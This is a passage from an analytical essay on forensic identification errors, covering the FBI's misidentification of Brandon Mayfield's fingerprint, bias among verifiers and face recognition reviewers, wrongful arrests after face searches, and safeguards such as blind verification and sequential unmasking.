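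That same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that print 17 came from Daoud's right middle finger. They had also matched print 20, from the same bag, to his right thumb. Daoud's print fitted the upper-left area of print 17, which Mayfield's didn't. The judge released Mayfield to home detention on May 20.

The FBI examiners disagreed even when they had Daoud's prints to compare. Two suggested that Mayfield might have left the lower part of the latent and Daoud the upper part. After an overnight review, the laboratory declared on May 24 that the latent was of "no value". Wieners said this was partly because a colleague could make it fit both men. In July, the laboratory reported that the print was Daoud's, after three examiners had each charted roughly 20 points of similarity.

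### What the agreement was worth

By May 19, three other experts had endorsed Green's conclusion. Their agreement should have reassured the judge only to the extent that they were more likely to endorse a correct identification than a false one.

The table assumes that a verifier confirms 95% of correct identifications. It shows how much each agreement would increase the odds of a match, depending on how often the verifier would also confirm a false identification. The 28% rate comes from the more deceptive of Koehler and Liu's two pairs, and the other figures are invented.

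| Type of verification | False identifications confirmed | One agreement multiplies the odds by | Three agreements multiply them by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, ordinary wrong candidate | 5% | 19 | About 6,900 |
| Independent, exceptionally close non-match | 28% | 3.4 | About 39 |
| Verifier knows the conclusion and expects to agree | 50% | 1.9 | About 7 |

Under the assumptions in the last row, a verifier declines to confirm 50% of false identifications but only 5% of correct ones. One refusal therefore divides the odds that the identification is correct by ten, which outweighs three confirmations. The Spanish report came from a laboratory willing to disagree with the FBI, so it deserved far more weight than it got.

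The experiments described earlier don't suggest that verifiers usually copy a false identification. But Massey and Moses judged a much closer non-match than most verifiers in those experiments probably did, and they knew the FBI had already identified the print as Mayfield's. Moses later said his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification" once he had found eight shared minutiae. He had first been unsure whether the print's upper-left area came from the same finger as the rest. Then, much as Green had done, he decided that it might come from another finger or person because it didn't match Mayfield's prints.

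FBI examiners told the Inspector General that verifiers very rarely refused to confirm an identification. Wieners had never had to settle such a dispute since becoming unit chief in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. Perhaps the first examiners were careful because they knew that a colleague would check their work, or perhaps verifiers caught almost none of their mistakes. The rarity of disputes fits both explanations, so it didn't prove that verification worked.

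### Where the two inquiries disagreed

The FBI had also convened an international panel of seven experts, who met for two days in June 2004. *Report on the Erroneous Fingerprint Individualization in the Madrid Train Bombing Case* (Stacey, 2005) summarises their views. The panel agreed that the four-step ACE-V procedure was sound but that the examiners had misapplied it. The Inspector General, who had more time, more witnesses and the charts of the Daoud identification, disagreed with several panel members about the causes of the error.

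| Possible cause | International panel | Inspector General |
|---|---|---|
| Faith in the computer search | The "power" of the match helped create an expectation | Not persuasive, as Mayfield ranked fourth and most searches produce no identification |
| Pressure of a major terrorism case | Contributed to the error | Not enough evidence, but a risk in future cases |
| Verifiers' knowledge of Green's conclusion | "Tainted" the later examinations | Not enough evidence that it swayed Massey, though Wieners admitted bias |
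| Mayfield's religion | Outside the panel's task | No role in the identification, but probably contributed to the failure to reconsider it |

The Inspector General is more convincing about the search. Green may have treated the resemblance as though he had come across it by chance, when the software had searched the prints of 47 million people to find it. He had already rejected many candidates, so he wasn't simply accepting what the computer offered.

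The Inspector General's case is weaker on verification. The Inspector General notes that Moses agreed with the identification too, although he didn't work for the FBI. This is good evidence that pressure from colleagues wasn't the whole explanation. But Moses also knew the FBI's conclusion, so his agreement can't show that such knowledge is harmless.

The argument about pressure has a similar gap. The Inspector General reasoned that Green was under the same pressure with the seven other latents and identified nobody. But if pressure lowers the amount of agreement an examiner requires, it will produce a false identification only when a candidate nearly meets the usual requirement. The other seven latents may not have had a candidate that close.

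The FBI's rules could have added to the pressure to make an identification. If an examiner could neither identify nor exclude a candidate, the usual practice was to call the latent print "no value" and not tell investigators about the possible suspect. An examiner with a borderline candidate in a bombing case therefore had to identify him or let him drop out of the investigation. Hall and Player found that telling examiners a print came from a murder case made little difference to their conclusions, but the examiners in that study didn't face this choice.

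The evidence about religion is clearer because it shows at what stage the examiners learned of Mayfield's. The FBI record that Green consulted didn't mention it, and the examiners didn't know it when they made the identification, but they did by the time the Spanish police objected. Wieners conceded that the laboratory might have looked again with more scepticism if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American television commercials.

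The Inspector General concluded that Mayfield's legal representation of a terrorist and other facts, including his religion, had probably contributed to the failure to reconsider the identification. The similarity of the prints and the laboratory's overconfidence were more important. In its written reply, the FBI said the review had concluded that religion played no part in the identification or the investigation, which is accurate only about the original identification.

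### How common are errors like this?

Ken Smith, a US Postal Inspection Service examiner on the international panel, had spent 14 years on a board that investigated complaints of false identifications by certified examiners. He told the Inspector General that he had encountered 25 to 30 such errors, mostly at local agencies, and that all but one involved a candidate from a computer search.

Smith's count shows that Mayfield's case isn't unique, but it gives no error rate, because nobody knows how many correct identifications the same examiners made with and without a search. If half of their identifications came from searches, errors would be 24 to 29 times as common among those from searches as among the rest, but only about 1.3 to 1.5 times as common if 95% came from searches.

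The count also leaves out errors that nobody noticed or reported. The FBI's error came to light because another laboratory examined the same latent print, disagreed with the FBI, and then found the true source. A false identification in a local burglary would seldom get that much scrutiny.

After the error, the FBI reviewed earlier cases in which a search had led it to identify a single latent print. Gische reports in *The Madrid Fingerprint Error* that the reviewers found no false identifications. This is reassuring, but reviewers can miss an error for the same reasons verifiers do, especially if they know the original conclusion.

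Other documented misidentifications don't clearly involve a database search. *More Than Zero* (Cole, 2005) discusses Stephan Cowans, whose conviction for shooting a Boston police officer was overturned in January 2004, a few months before the FBI withdrew its identification of Mayfield. An LLRX bibliography on fingerprint evidence includes the more recent case of Lana Canen. An Indiana court convicted her of felony murder in 2005, and a court vacated the conviction more than seven years later.

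## Do people who check face recognition matches make the same errors?

Police forces and passport offices search face databases much as fingerprint laboratories search print databases, and a human reviewer then checks the candidates.

Many of these reviewers have far less training than a fingerprint examiner. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* cites a 2023 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training. Untrained users at seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches.

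### Lists of passport photographs

The Australian Passport Office compares each applicant's photograph with those of existing passport holders, to catch people who apply for a second passport under another name. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested how well people check the resulting candidate lists. The software searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight most similar faces. On half of the lists, the experimenters replaced the lowest-ranked face with an older photograph of the applicant. They then shuffled the faces, so the test can't show whether rank affects reviewers.

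Participants had 18 seconds per list to pick out the applicant or answer that the applicant was absent.

| Group | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 48 students and members of the public | 47.6% |
| 24 passport staff who review such lists at work | 48.1% |
| 7 specialist face examiners | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "absent" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the passport staff, but would never have caught a fraud. Someone who picked one of the nine possible answers at random would have scored 11%, so the staff were clearly getting some useful information from the faces. However, they were no more accurate than students, even though they checked an average of 60 lists a day.

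White and colleagues also found no relationship between accuracy and length of employment, which ranged from a few months to decades among the passport office staff. One likely reason is that officers seldom hear about the fraudulent applications they overlook, so they rarely get the chance to learn from these mistakes.

The specialists picked wrong faces much less often than the other groups, but when the applicant was on the list, they were just as likely as the others to answer "absent". Fingerprint examiners similarly very rarely identify the wrong person but often fail to identify the right one.

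The 69.1% is a rough figure because it comes from only seven specialists, and the study can't show why they did better. They had more training than the review staff, worked alongside other specialists and spent more of their time on detailed comparisons. They may also have stayed in the job because they were good at it. Natural ability can produce scores this high. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports that seven "super-recognizers", people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, scored 76% on a candidate-list test, against 69% for forensic examiners and 46% for students. The difference between the super-recognizers and the examiners could easily be due to chance.

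Expertise with fingerprints doesn't make someone an expert on faces. UNSW, the university where White works, describes a test with difficult pairs of photographs in which trained face examiners outperformed the other groups, including the 53 fingerprint examiners and 31 students who served as controls (UNSW, 2018).

Matches were much more common in the passport test than in real work. Half of the test's lists contained one, but White and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reports that participants in White and colleagues' study picked a wrong face from 55% of the lists without a match. At that rate, passport staff would flag about 220 honest applicants for every fraudulent one they received. That would be unworkable,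 so staff presumably require a closer resemblance in their daily work than they did in the test. This would reduce false alarms but let more frauds through, and people also tend to overlook things they rarely encounter.

### Longer lists and better software

Police searches can return far more than eight faces. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, tested experienced and inexperienced reviewers on lists of different lengths. With 100 faces, both groups found the right person less often, picked a wrong person more often, took longer and felt less confident.

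Correct answers tended to come quickly, and reviewers who didn't find a match early seem to have guessed. Dror and Wertheim found that a candidate's position on the list swayed fingerprint examiners most in quick comparisons. The two findings are compatible, since a quick answer can mean either that the match was obvious or that the reviewer skimmed the list.

Better software can also make the reviewer's task harder. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment by Clothier and colleagues that compared an older face recognition program with a newer one. The wrong faces on the newer program's lists looked more like the person in the search photograph, and examiners made more errors with those lists, whether or not the right person was on them.

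An agency may still have reason to replace its old software, because the newer program also puts the right person on the list more often. Suppose the old software lists the right person in 80% of searches and examiners find 70% of those people. Together they find 56%. If the new software lists 97% but examiners find only 60% of those, the total is 58%. In this invented example, the software improves by 17 percentage points but the overall result improves by only 2, so testing the software alone would greatly overstate the benefit.

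A stricter match threshold has a similar effect. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of photographs that four commercial programs had wrongly matched. Some errors occurred at a lenient setting, which falsely matches between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 comparisons of different people. Others persisted at much stricter settings, with false match rates as low as nearly one in a million. They showed the pairs to 801 untrained volunteers without revealing the software's results.

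The volunteers caught some false matches at every setting, but fewer at the stricter ones. The software had already rejected the pairs that were easy to tell apart, so the remaining false matches were mostly between people who look alike.

A strict threshold is still worthwhile. If it reduces the number of false matches from 100 to 1, and the share that reviewers catch falls from 80% to 50%, the number they miss drops from 20 to an average of 0.5. But an agency can't estimate the combined error rate by multiplying the software's error rate by the reviewers' usual one. The two aren't independent, because the reviewers see only the cases the software got wrong.

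Edakoth and colleagues also found that reviewers caught errors from some programs more often than errors from others, and they suggest that agencies consider this when choosing software. This is sensible, but each volunteer judged only nine wrongly matched pairs, all from one program, so a few unusual faces could account for much of the difference between programs.

### What a "same person" label does

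In many jobs, the reviewer sees the software's conclusion next to the photographs. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested the effect of this on 376 paid volunteers and analyzed the results from 343. Each volunteer judged 12 difficult pairs of faces. One group saw only the photographs. The others also saw a label that supposedly came from a computer or another human. Each pair was labeled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the rest, so the labels carried no information.

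| Label on the pair | Different people judged to be the same | Same person judged to be the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The "same person" label made volunteers more willing to accept a match, whether or not the match was correct. In signal detection terms, their threshold for accepting a match shifted, but their ability to tell matching from non-matching pairs didn't detectably change. Howard and colleagues conclude that the labels didn't distract volunteers from the faces. Such distraction was an earlier explanation for these effects. As with fingerprints, though, we can't tell from the answers whether volunteers accepted matches with less resemblance or saw the faces as more alike.

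Labels had almost the same effect whether they came from the computer or a human, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgment than a computer's. The apparent automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to move toward any answer already given.

People follow the algorithm's label more when the faces are harder to see. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with 150 people and digitally added a surgical mask to one face in some of the pairs. Without masks, people wrongly judged 21% of the pairs of different people to be the same person when the label was "same person" and 16% when it was "different people". With masks, they did so for 33% and 13% of the pairs. People were less accurate with masked faces but just as confident, so they may not have noticed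 how much they were relying on the label.

In a second study, with 497 people and the same masked faces, the experimenters told participants that the software was right either 65% or 95% of the time. Its labels were actually right half the time, as before. The gap between the two labels was 5 percentage points for people who heard "65%" and 11 points for those who heard "95%", compared with 20 points in the first study, where nobody heard a figure. People who aren't given a figure may assume that the software is nearly perfect. The drop from 20 points to 11 is less certain than it looks, because the two figures come from volunteers in separate studies.

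### People and software together

Labels that are right half of the time are useful for measuring bias, but no agency would buy software that inaccurate. Carragher and Hancock studied how people use a more accurate system. Their participants, members of the British public, first judged 84 pairs of faces alone. They then judged another 84 pairs, with or without a simulated system's answers. The experimenters took these answers from a real program and reversed a few for pairs that it had scored closest to its threshold. In most of the experiments, they told participants exactly how accurate the system was.

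*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) describes a similar test with 129 Americans, who saw each pair of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. The table combines the results of the two studies.

| Study and kind of help | People alone | People with the system | System alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carragher and Hancock: answer only | 75% | 83% | 97.6% |
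| Carragher and Hancock: answer and similarity score | 76% | 87% | 97.6% |
| Carragher and Hancock: answer from a less accurate system | 77% | 84% | 92.9% |
| Carragher and Hancock: answer from a nearly useless system | 74% | 74% | 54.8% |
| Hua and colleagues: answer, under time limits | 65% | 79% | 92.3% |

Good software made people more accurate, but in every case they would have done better to copy its answers. In the first row, the system was wrong on 2 of the 84 pairs, while the people it assisted were wrong on about 14. Even if they accepted both of its wrong answers, they must have overruled about 12 correct ones.

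On average, these participants trusted face recognition too little, yet their accuracy fell on the pairs where its answer was wrong. They had little idea when to trust it. In one of Carragher and Hancock's experiments, the system's errors were on pairs that nearly everyone judges correctly without help, and participants still often failed to correct them.

How much could a perfect reviewer have added? If a person and a system make independent errors, and someone combines their evidence in the best possible way, their joint ability to tell matches from non-matches is

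*d′ of the team = √(d′ of the person² + d′ of the system²).*

The participants in the first row had an average *d′* of 1.67 alone, and the system had a *d′* of 3.96. The best possible team would have a *d′* of 4.30, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 98.4%, compared with 97.6% for the system alone. The actual teams averaged 2.34. Having a person check the same photographs again could therefore improve accuracy only slightly, but could reduce it a lot. The possible gain is even smaller in practice, because some of the same faces are difficult for both people and software.

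A reviewer may be more useful for checking things the software doesn't consider, such as a scar, a tattoo, or a record that the person was somewhere else. None of these experiments gave participants that kind of information.

The time limits in Hua and colleagues' experiment made people rely on the system more, and it helped them most when they saw the faces for only two seconds. The experimenters had also expected people in a hurry to accept more of the system's errors. Accuracy on the pairs it got wrong fell by 44% at two seconds and 31% at ten, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. There were only two such pairs at each time limit, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

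Participants also rated their confidence before they saw the system's answer. Those who had been guessing switched to that answer on 30% of the pairs where it was right and 33% of the pairs where it was wrong. Those who had felt certain switched on 6.7% of pairs in both cases. Participants seem to have switched because they doubted their own answers, and this doubt did not help them notice when the system was wrong.

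### A score or a bare verdict

Carragher and Hancock found no significant benefit from adding a similarity score, although one might help reviewers decide when to trust the software, because the software's errors tend to have scores close to its threshold. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, looked for subtler effects and made the task more like a border check, where impostors are rare. Only 16 of the 160 pairs showed different people. The software was right about all 160, and the experimenters told participants that it had been more than 99.9% accurate in earlier tests.

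None of the 110 participants matched the software's perfect result, though all of them could have by copying its answers. Those who saw its scores were about as accurate as those who saw only "match" or "mismatch". But those who saw the scores changed their confidence a lot when the score was far from the threshold and only a little when it was close. Those who saw only the verdict changed their confidence about equally for every pair, so they were overconfident on pairs with scores close to the threshold.

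The people who saw only verdicts were also more inclined to answer "match" than the score group, and so missed more of the rare impostors. Mueller and colleagues attribute this to the verdicts. But another 111 people who saw no computer output leaned toward "match" about as much as the verdict group, and significantly more than the score group. The score may therefore have weakened a tendency that people already had. Whichever explanation is right, the result favours showing the score over the verdict alone, at least when the score is accurate.

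### Random scores and criminal records

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* tested the effect of meaningless scores. In the study, 149 members of the American public played a face examiner in two robbery cases. In each case, they compared a photograph of the robber with three candidates that a search had supposedly returned. The correct answer was "none of them" in both cases.

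In one case, the experimenters randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the candidate with the score of 98 as the most similar to the robber, at an average of 4.21 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.58 and 3.20 for the others. But the scores had no detectable effect on whom participants identified. Of the 110 who picked someone, 34.5% chose the candidate scored 98, 31.8% the one scored 90 and 33.6% the one scored 84.

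The candidate with the highest score was always listed first, so that candidate should have attracted extra picks if people favoured either the top place or the top score. This is the closest these face experiments come to Dror and Wertheim's test of position, and it found no effect on decisions. But with 110 people, the first candidate's true share of picks could be anywhere from about 26% to 44%, so a moderate effect is still possible. The higher similarity ratings might also be due partly to the candidate's place, not just the score.

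In the other case, the experimenters randomly described one candidate as having convictions for similar crimes, one as having been in prison at the time of the robbery, and one as having served in the Coast Guard. Of the 84 people who picked someone, 51.2% chose the candidate with the convictions, 26.2% the one who had been in prison and 22.6% the Coast Guard veteran. Many people picked nobody, so about 29% of all participants misidentified the candidate with the convictions.

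A criminal record thus seems to have swayed decisions when a confidence score didn't. The comparison is weak, however, because all the faces in the first case were white and all those in the second were Black, while most participants were white. The difference may have come from the faces rather than the type of information. Many participants were also inattentive. When asked which of six statements about the candidates were true, 128 of the 149 made at least two mistakes. Some of them may have noticed that a candidate had been in prison without realising that this gave him a perfect alibi.

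### From a match to an arrest

After a search, police may put the chosen person's photograph in a line-up and ask a witness to pick out the culprit. The line-up usually also includes five photographs of people known to be innocent, called fillers. Argueta and colleagues argue that the line-up is often not an independent check on the match, because the software has selected the suspect for looking like the culprit.

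Suppose a witness picks the culprit 50% of the time when the culprit is in the line-up, and picks an ordinary innocent suspect 5% of the time. A pick then multiplies the odds of guilt by ten. If a face recognition search found the suspect, and the witness would pick an innocent look-alike 25% of the time, a pick only doubles the odds, even if the witness is just as sincere.

Argueta and colleagues searched collections of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 mugshots for the person who looked most like a "culprit" but was someone else, and put that person in a line-up. The larger the collection, the more often participants chose the innocent look-alike, and the more confident they were in their mistake. The fillers were the same for every collection size and came from further down the results for the collection of 5,000, so the suspect from the largest collection stood out the most. Police might reduce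 this difference by choosing more similar fillers, but the witness would then be more likely to pick a filler. The test used only eight culprits, all of them Black men, so the size of the effect could be quite different for other faces.

The arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit in 2020 followed this sequence. The Michigan State Police ran the search, which returned 243 candidates, and an examiner chose the one ranked ninth. Like the FBI examiner who picked Brandon Mayfield from fourth place, this examiner can't simply have accepted the top-ranked candidate. According to Williams's lawsuit, a security contractor who had watched the video of the theft but hadn't been in the shop then picked him from a line-up. If so, the line-up was a third comparison with the same footage, after the software's and the examiner's, and added very little evidence. The city settled the lawsuit in 2024 before a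 trial could test the allegation.

In Porcha Woodruff's case, a search with an image from surveillance video returned an old booking photograph of her. Police then put an outdated driving licence photograph of her in the line-up, although a newer one existed, and the victim picked her. Woodruff had been eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim hadn't described the culprit as pregnant. Prosecutors later dropped the case. This victim had seen the culprit in person, so the line-up was better evidence than a second viewing of a video. But the pregnancy was a clear reason to doubt the match, and comparing two faces could not have revealed it.

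Argueta and colleagues list seven other wrongful arrests in which a witness picked the wrong person from a line-up after a face recognition search, including that of Robert Dillon in Florida. An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 forbids police to hold a line-up for a suspect they found through face recognition unless they have other evidence against that person. Argueta and colleagues think such a law might have prevented many of the known wrongful arrests.

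*Peepers & Pixels* (2025), which examines how well people recognise faces in low-resolution images, places more of the blame on the investigations. Police in these cases frequently failed to check alibis or collect key evidence, and the technology is supposed to support an ordinary investigation, not replace one. This is a fair defence of the software but a weaker defence of the whole procedure, because a detective given a confident match may decide that an alibi isn't worth checking. The FBI's investigators likewise treated Mayfield's lack of travel records as a sign of false documents.

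These cases show how errors can get past a reviewer, but like Ken Smith's count of false fingerprint identifications, they don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches police ran or how many of the reviewers' picks were right. The nearly 60,000 searches by untrained federal users can't serve as the total, since local police forces made most of the known arrests. The list of errors is also incomplete, because it includes people who could prove their innocence and whose cases became public, but not those who were wrongly accused and took a plea deal, or whom police questioned and released. Even a complete count of wrongful arrests wouldn't measure reviewers' accuracy, because an arrest also depends on the witness, the detective and often a judge.

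### How faces differ from fingerprints

Searches of large face and fingerprint databases find wrong candidates that are unusually hard to reject. In both fields, outside information also has more influence when the image is poor. A label affected judgments of masked faces more than judgments of uncovered ones, and the presence of a second print affected examiners' use of borderline latent prints the most.

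Participants in the passport study made false identifications far more often than fingerprint examiners. They picked someone from 55% of lists with eight wrong candidates. In the 2025 fingerprint test by Hicklin and colleagues, examiners made a false identification in 0.2% of comparisons with wrong candidates. At that rate, they would make a false identification on at most 1.6% of such lists.

Part of the gap comes from the tests. People in the passport study had to choose a face or answer "absent", whereas fingerprint examiners declined to reach a conclusion on about 30% of the nonmated pairs. The fingerprint examiners also had much more than 18 seconds, and faces change more over the years than fingerprint ridges do. But these differences would have to be enormous to explain an error rate about 35 times as high, and the face examiners' better results suggest that the reviewers' skill matters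 too.

Training may also affect how people respond to someone else's answer. A "same person" label made untrained people accept more false matches, and wrong prompts similarly swayed the medical students in Langenburg and colleagues' fingerprint study. The trained examiners in that study became more cautious, though perhaps only because they suspected the answer was planted.

The studies of labels and scores on faces can't settle this, because all six used members of the public. None of them varied the true match's position in a ranked list, which Dror and Wertheim did with fingerprints. Until someone runs these experiments with specialist face examiners, the fingerprint results are probably the better guide to how they respond to a machine's answer. The results from students and the public are more relevant to a detective or passport officer with little training, even one who has checked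 candidate lists for years.

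## Which safeguards reduce these errors, and what do they cost?

A laboratory can't keep look-alikes out of a database, but it can control what its examiners know, when they learn it and who checks their conclusions. Researchers have tested how some of these safeguards affect errors, while others are supported mainly by argument.

| Safeguard | Error it targets | Evidence that it reduces errors | Main cost |
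|---|---|---|---|
| Recording the latent print's features first | Seeing features because the exemplar has them | Argument and past cases | Time on every search |
| Withholding case details | Conclusions that follow a story | Experiments with mixed results | Someone has to filter the information |
| Hiding scores and shuffling the list | Position effects and automation bias | Argument (experiments show the bias, not the cure) | Lost information and extra comparisons |
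| Blind verification | Repeating a colleague's mistake | Indirect, from tests of independent examiners | A second full examination |
| Disguised test cases | Errors that nobody notices | Measures errors, but may not reduce them | Work on invented crimes |
| Adding prints from innocent people | False identification of a suspect | Experiments with students | Missed matches and weaker exclusions |

### Recording the latent print first

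In the Mayfield case, Terry Green changed his reading of the latent print after he saw a similar exemplar. Linear sequential unmasking is meant to expose such changes. The examiner studies the latent print alone and records its features before seeing the exemplar. The examiner may revise that record later but has to mark any changes.

The Dutch national police's AFIS locks the examiner's analysis before it displays the exemplar. Gibb and Riemen describe how the examiner first marks each feature green if it is clear, yellow if something is there but its type is uncertain, and red if it lies in a distorted area. After seeing the exemplar, the examiner uses blue for any feature noticed only with its help. FBI examiners mark such additions on a second photograph and leave the first untouched.

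Only two of the 15 minutiae on Green's chart were unchanged from the marks he had made for the search. Those marks weren't a full analysis, but comparing them with the chart would still have given a verifier good reason to worry. A verifier can't tell from such a record which reading is right, however, and one of Green's changes was correct.

A ban on revisions would go too far. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) cites Dror's warning that a strictly linear method may throw "the baby out with the bathwater". He suggested allowing some re-analysis with detailed documentation. The FBI allows this, and its trainers tell examiners to treat late changes with caution. But no rule gives a late feature less weight, so an examiner can document a doubtful fork and still count it in full.

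Dror and Kukucka proposed an expanded form of the method in 2021 that covers forensic decisions involving no comparison, such as how to interpret a crime scene. It orders information by its relevance, objectivity and power to bias. In an AFIS search, the examiner would presumably see the latent print first, then the exemplars, and the software's scores last.

The main drawback of documenting every latent print before viewing the candidates is the time it takes. *Latent Print Comparison and Examiner Conclusions* (Gardner, Kelley and Neuman, 2020) reports that examiners at the Houston Forensic Science Center found a possible match for 20.7% of the 11,812 prints they entered into an AFIS in 2018. At that rate, about four in five full records would describe prints with no possible match. The Inspector General had originally suggested that examiners look briefly at the candidates first and document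 the latent only if a candidate looked promising. This would save most of the work, but examiners would then see the exemplar first in the cases where it could mislead them. The FBI did not make this exception.

### Keeping case details from the examiner

An examiner needs to know what surface a print was on and which powder or chemical brought it out, because both affect how the ridges look. A suspect's alibi or criminal history provides no information about the ridges. Gibb and Riemen report that in the Netherlands, only the examiner who assesses the print's quality and decides how much effort to spend on it knows the circumstances of the case. The other examiners see little more than a case number, and they don't work on cases from their own region.

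Someone has to know the circumstances of the crime to judge which prints matter. If an attacker fled a flat through the hallway, a print in blood on the hallway wall is more informative than one on the inside of the front door, and the Dutch police search for a match to it more thoroughly.

The experiments described earlier support withholding information that suggests an answer, such as a claim that a pair of prints is a famous mismatch. They give much less support to hiding routine facts such as the type of crime, which had little detectable effect on examiners. Filtering takes little effort in a national force whose software does most of it. It takes more in a small department where the same person collects prints at the scene and later compares them.

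Laboratories also need to keep information about the suspect from examiners after the first conclusion. In the Mayfield case, the FBI's examiners had learned of his religion by the time the Spanish police objected to the identification. A laboratory could give a disputed print to a new examiner who has heard nothing about the suspect.

### Hiding scores and shuffling the list

Shuffling the candidates and removing their scores is meant to prevent the position effect that Dror and Wertheim found. But their examiners had no reason to think the order was meaningless, so the experiment doesn't show how people work through a list they know has been shuffled.

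Shuffling should reduce misses if examiners overlook low-ranked matches because they distrust the software's lower choices. But if they overlook them because they are tired by the 15th exemplar, shuffling should increase misses. Good software puts most true sources first, where the examiner is still fresh, and a random order would move about half of them to the bottom half of the list.

The case for hiding scores is weaker. Scores made no difference to the examiners in Dror and Wertheim's study, and in one face recognition experiment, accurate scores helped people adjust their confidence better than a verdict alone did.

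In 2023 the Dutch police still showed examiners the scores. Gibb and Riemen wrote that the force was considering removing the scores and shuffling the list, and they called for more research into how these changes would affect results and daily work.

We can estimate the extra work from the earlier example, in which 40% of 20-candidate lists contain the source and the source ranks first in 95% of those lists. Suppose examiners stop when they identify someone and never miss the source.

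| Order of the list | Comparisons when the source is listed | Comparisons per search overall | Searches with a false identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked | 1.5 | 12.6 | 2.4% |
| Shuffled | 10.5 | 16.2 | 3.1% |

Shuffling adds 29% to the work. It also adds false identifications, because examiners see more wrong candidates before they reach the right one. The last column assumes a 0.2% error rate at every position, so it leaves out any errors from trusting the first candidate too much. Shuffling is meant to prevent those errors, and nobody has measured how many there are. A laboratory that shuffles should at least require examiners to finish the list before they name anyone, although this would raise the average to 20 comparisons.

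A less drastic option is to reveal the ranking after the examiner has recorded a conclusion, so that the report can state the ranking separately. The FBI has adopted a small part of this idea by giving its blind verifiers photographs instead of images of the search screen, so that they don't learn that a computer proposed the candidate.

### Checking without knowing the first answer

After the Mayfield error, an FBI review team proposed blind verification, with decoys hidden among the prints and difficult non-matches in up to 10% of packages. Michael Wieners, who had endorsed the Mayfield identification, worked with several examiners to make decoys, but the process was difficult and took too long.

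The laboratory chose to blind-verify "single conclusions", cases in which examiners identify, exclude or call inconclusive only one latent print. These carry the highest risk because no second print from the same person backs up the first. Including exclusions keeps blind verifiers from assuming that every package contains a match. A supervisor picks a verifier from another team and supplies an unmarked photograph. Examiners told the Inspector General that they couldn't guess the first examiner's conclusion.

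The two FBI tests suggest that independent examiners catch most false identifications, although this protection would fail on the hardest close non-matches. The added benefit of hiding the first examiner's conclusion is less clear. In the study that Stevenage and Bennett describe, verifiers who knew the first conclusion also caught the false identifications, but they repeated every false exclusion, whereas independent examiners in the 2025 test repeated 15%. The studies used different prints and the first was tiny, but hiding the conclusion may help most with exclusions, which many laboratories don't verify at all.

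Verifying every exclusion would require much more work. If a laboratory runs 100 searches with 20 candidates each, its examiners make about 2,000 comparisons and, at the 2025 rates, about 29 identifications. Checking every comparison would take almost 70 times as much work as checking only the identifications.

It would take less work to have a second examiner compare only the first candidate on each list that ended without an identification. This would add about 70 comparisons. If 95% of listed sources rank first, it would give the laboratory a second chance to identify about 14 of the 15 sources the first examiner missed. That number would be lower if the prints that examiners miss also tend to rank lower. If these comparisons were mixed in with the 29 identifications, verifiers also couldn't assume that the first examiner had made an identification, and nobody would have to make decoys.

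### What else the FBI changed

The FBI's new rules address most of the specific mistakes in the Mayfield case. An examiner who attributes a difference between two prints to distortion now needs physical evidence of the distortion, and must be as confident in that explanation as in the identification. Examiners can rely on pores and ridge edges only where the latent print is reliable and was made with about the same pressure as the exemplar. The FBI's research had found that these details varied even between prints taken from the same person on the same day. New examiners now spend six weeks of their classroom training on the ACE-V procedure, up from about four hours before the error.

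If another laboratory disagrees, the FBI must document the dispute and blind-verify any later conclusion it reaches. But the FBI rejected the Inspector General's advice to let examiners answer "inconclusive" when they can't tell whether a difference is real or due to distortion. It feared that a "maybe" could lead to a wrongful arrest or conviction. In those cases, examiners still usually answer that the latent print has no value.

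By 2011, the Inspector General had closed 17 of the 18 recommendations from the original review. The follow-up used documents and interviews, mainly to check whether procedures had changed, and didn't measure whether examiners made fewer errors. Disputes between examiners had been extremely rare before the error, but every examiner interviewed for the follow-up had been involved in at least a few, which suggests that their behaviour did change.

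In the FBI's review of earlier identifications from database searches, examiners blind-verified 174 that each rested on a single print and confirmed them all. Blind verification makes this stronger evidence than an ordinary review, but the result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.7%, or somewhat more if the reviewers repeated some of the original examiners' errors.

The one recommendation still open was a review of death penalty cases. The Justice Department was supposed to send the FBI a monthly list of prisoners with execution dates, so that the laboratory could recheck any fingerprint work. The lists stopped in 2008 when the employee who prepared them went on leave and nobody took over. The FBI later checked the names of 144 people executed in the following three years. It had handled evidence in 15 of their cases, and its review found no errors.

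### How the Dutch police combine the safeguards

The Dutch workflow uses several of these safeguards at once. The steps below follow Gibb and Riemen, and Riemen manages the system.

1. The first examiner uploads the latent print, lets the software encode it and starts the search, but doesn't look at the result.
2. A second examiner reviews the candidate list, which shows exemplars, file numbers and scores but no names. If nothing matches, this examiner adjusts the encoding by hand and searches again.
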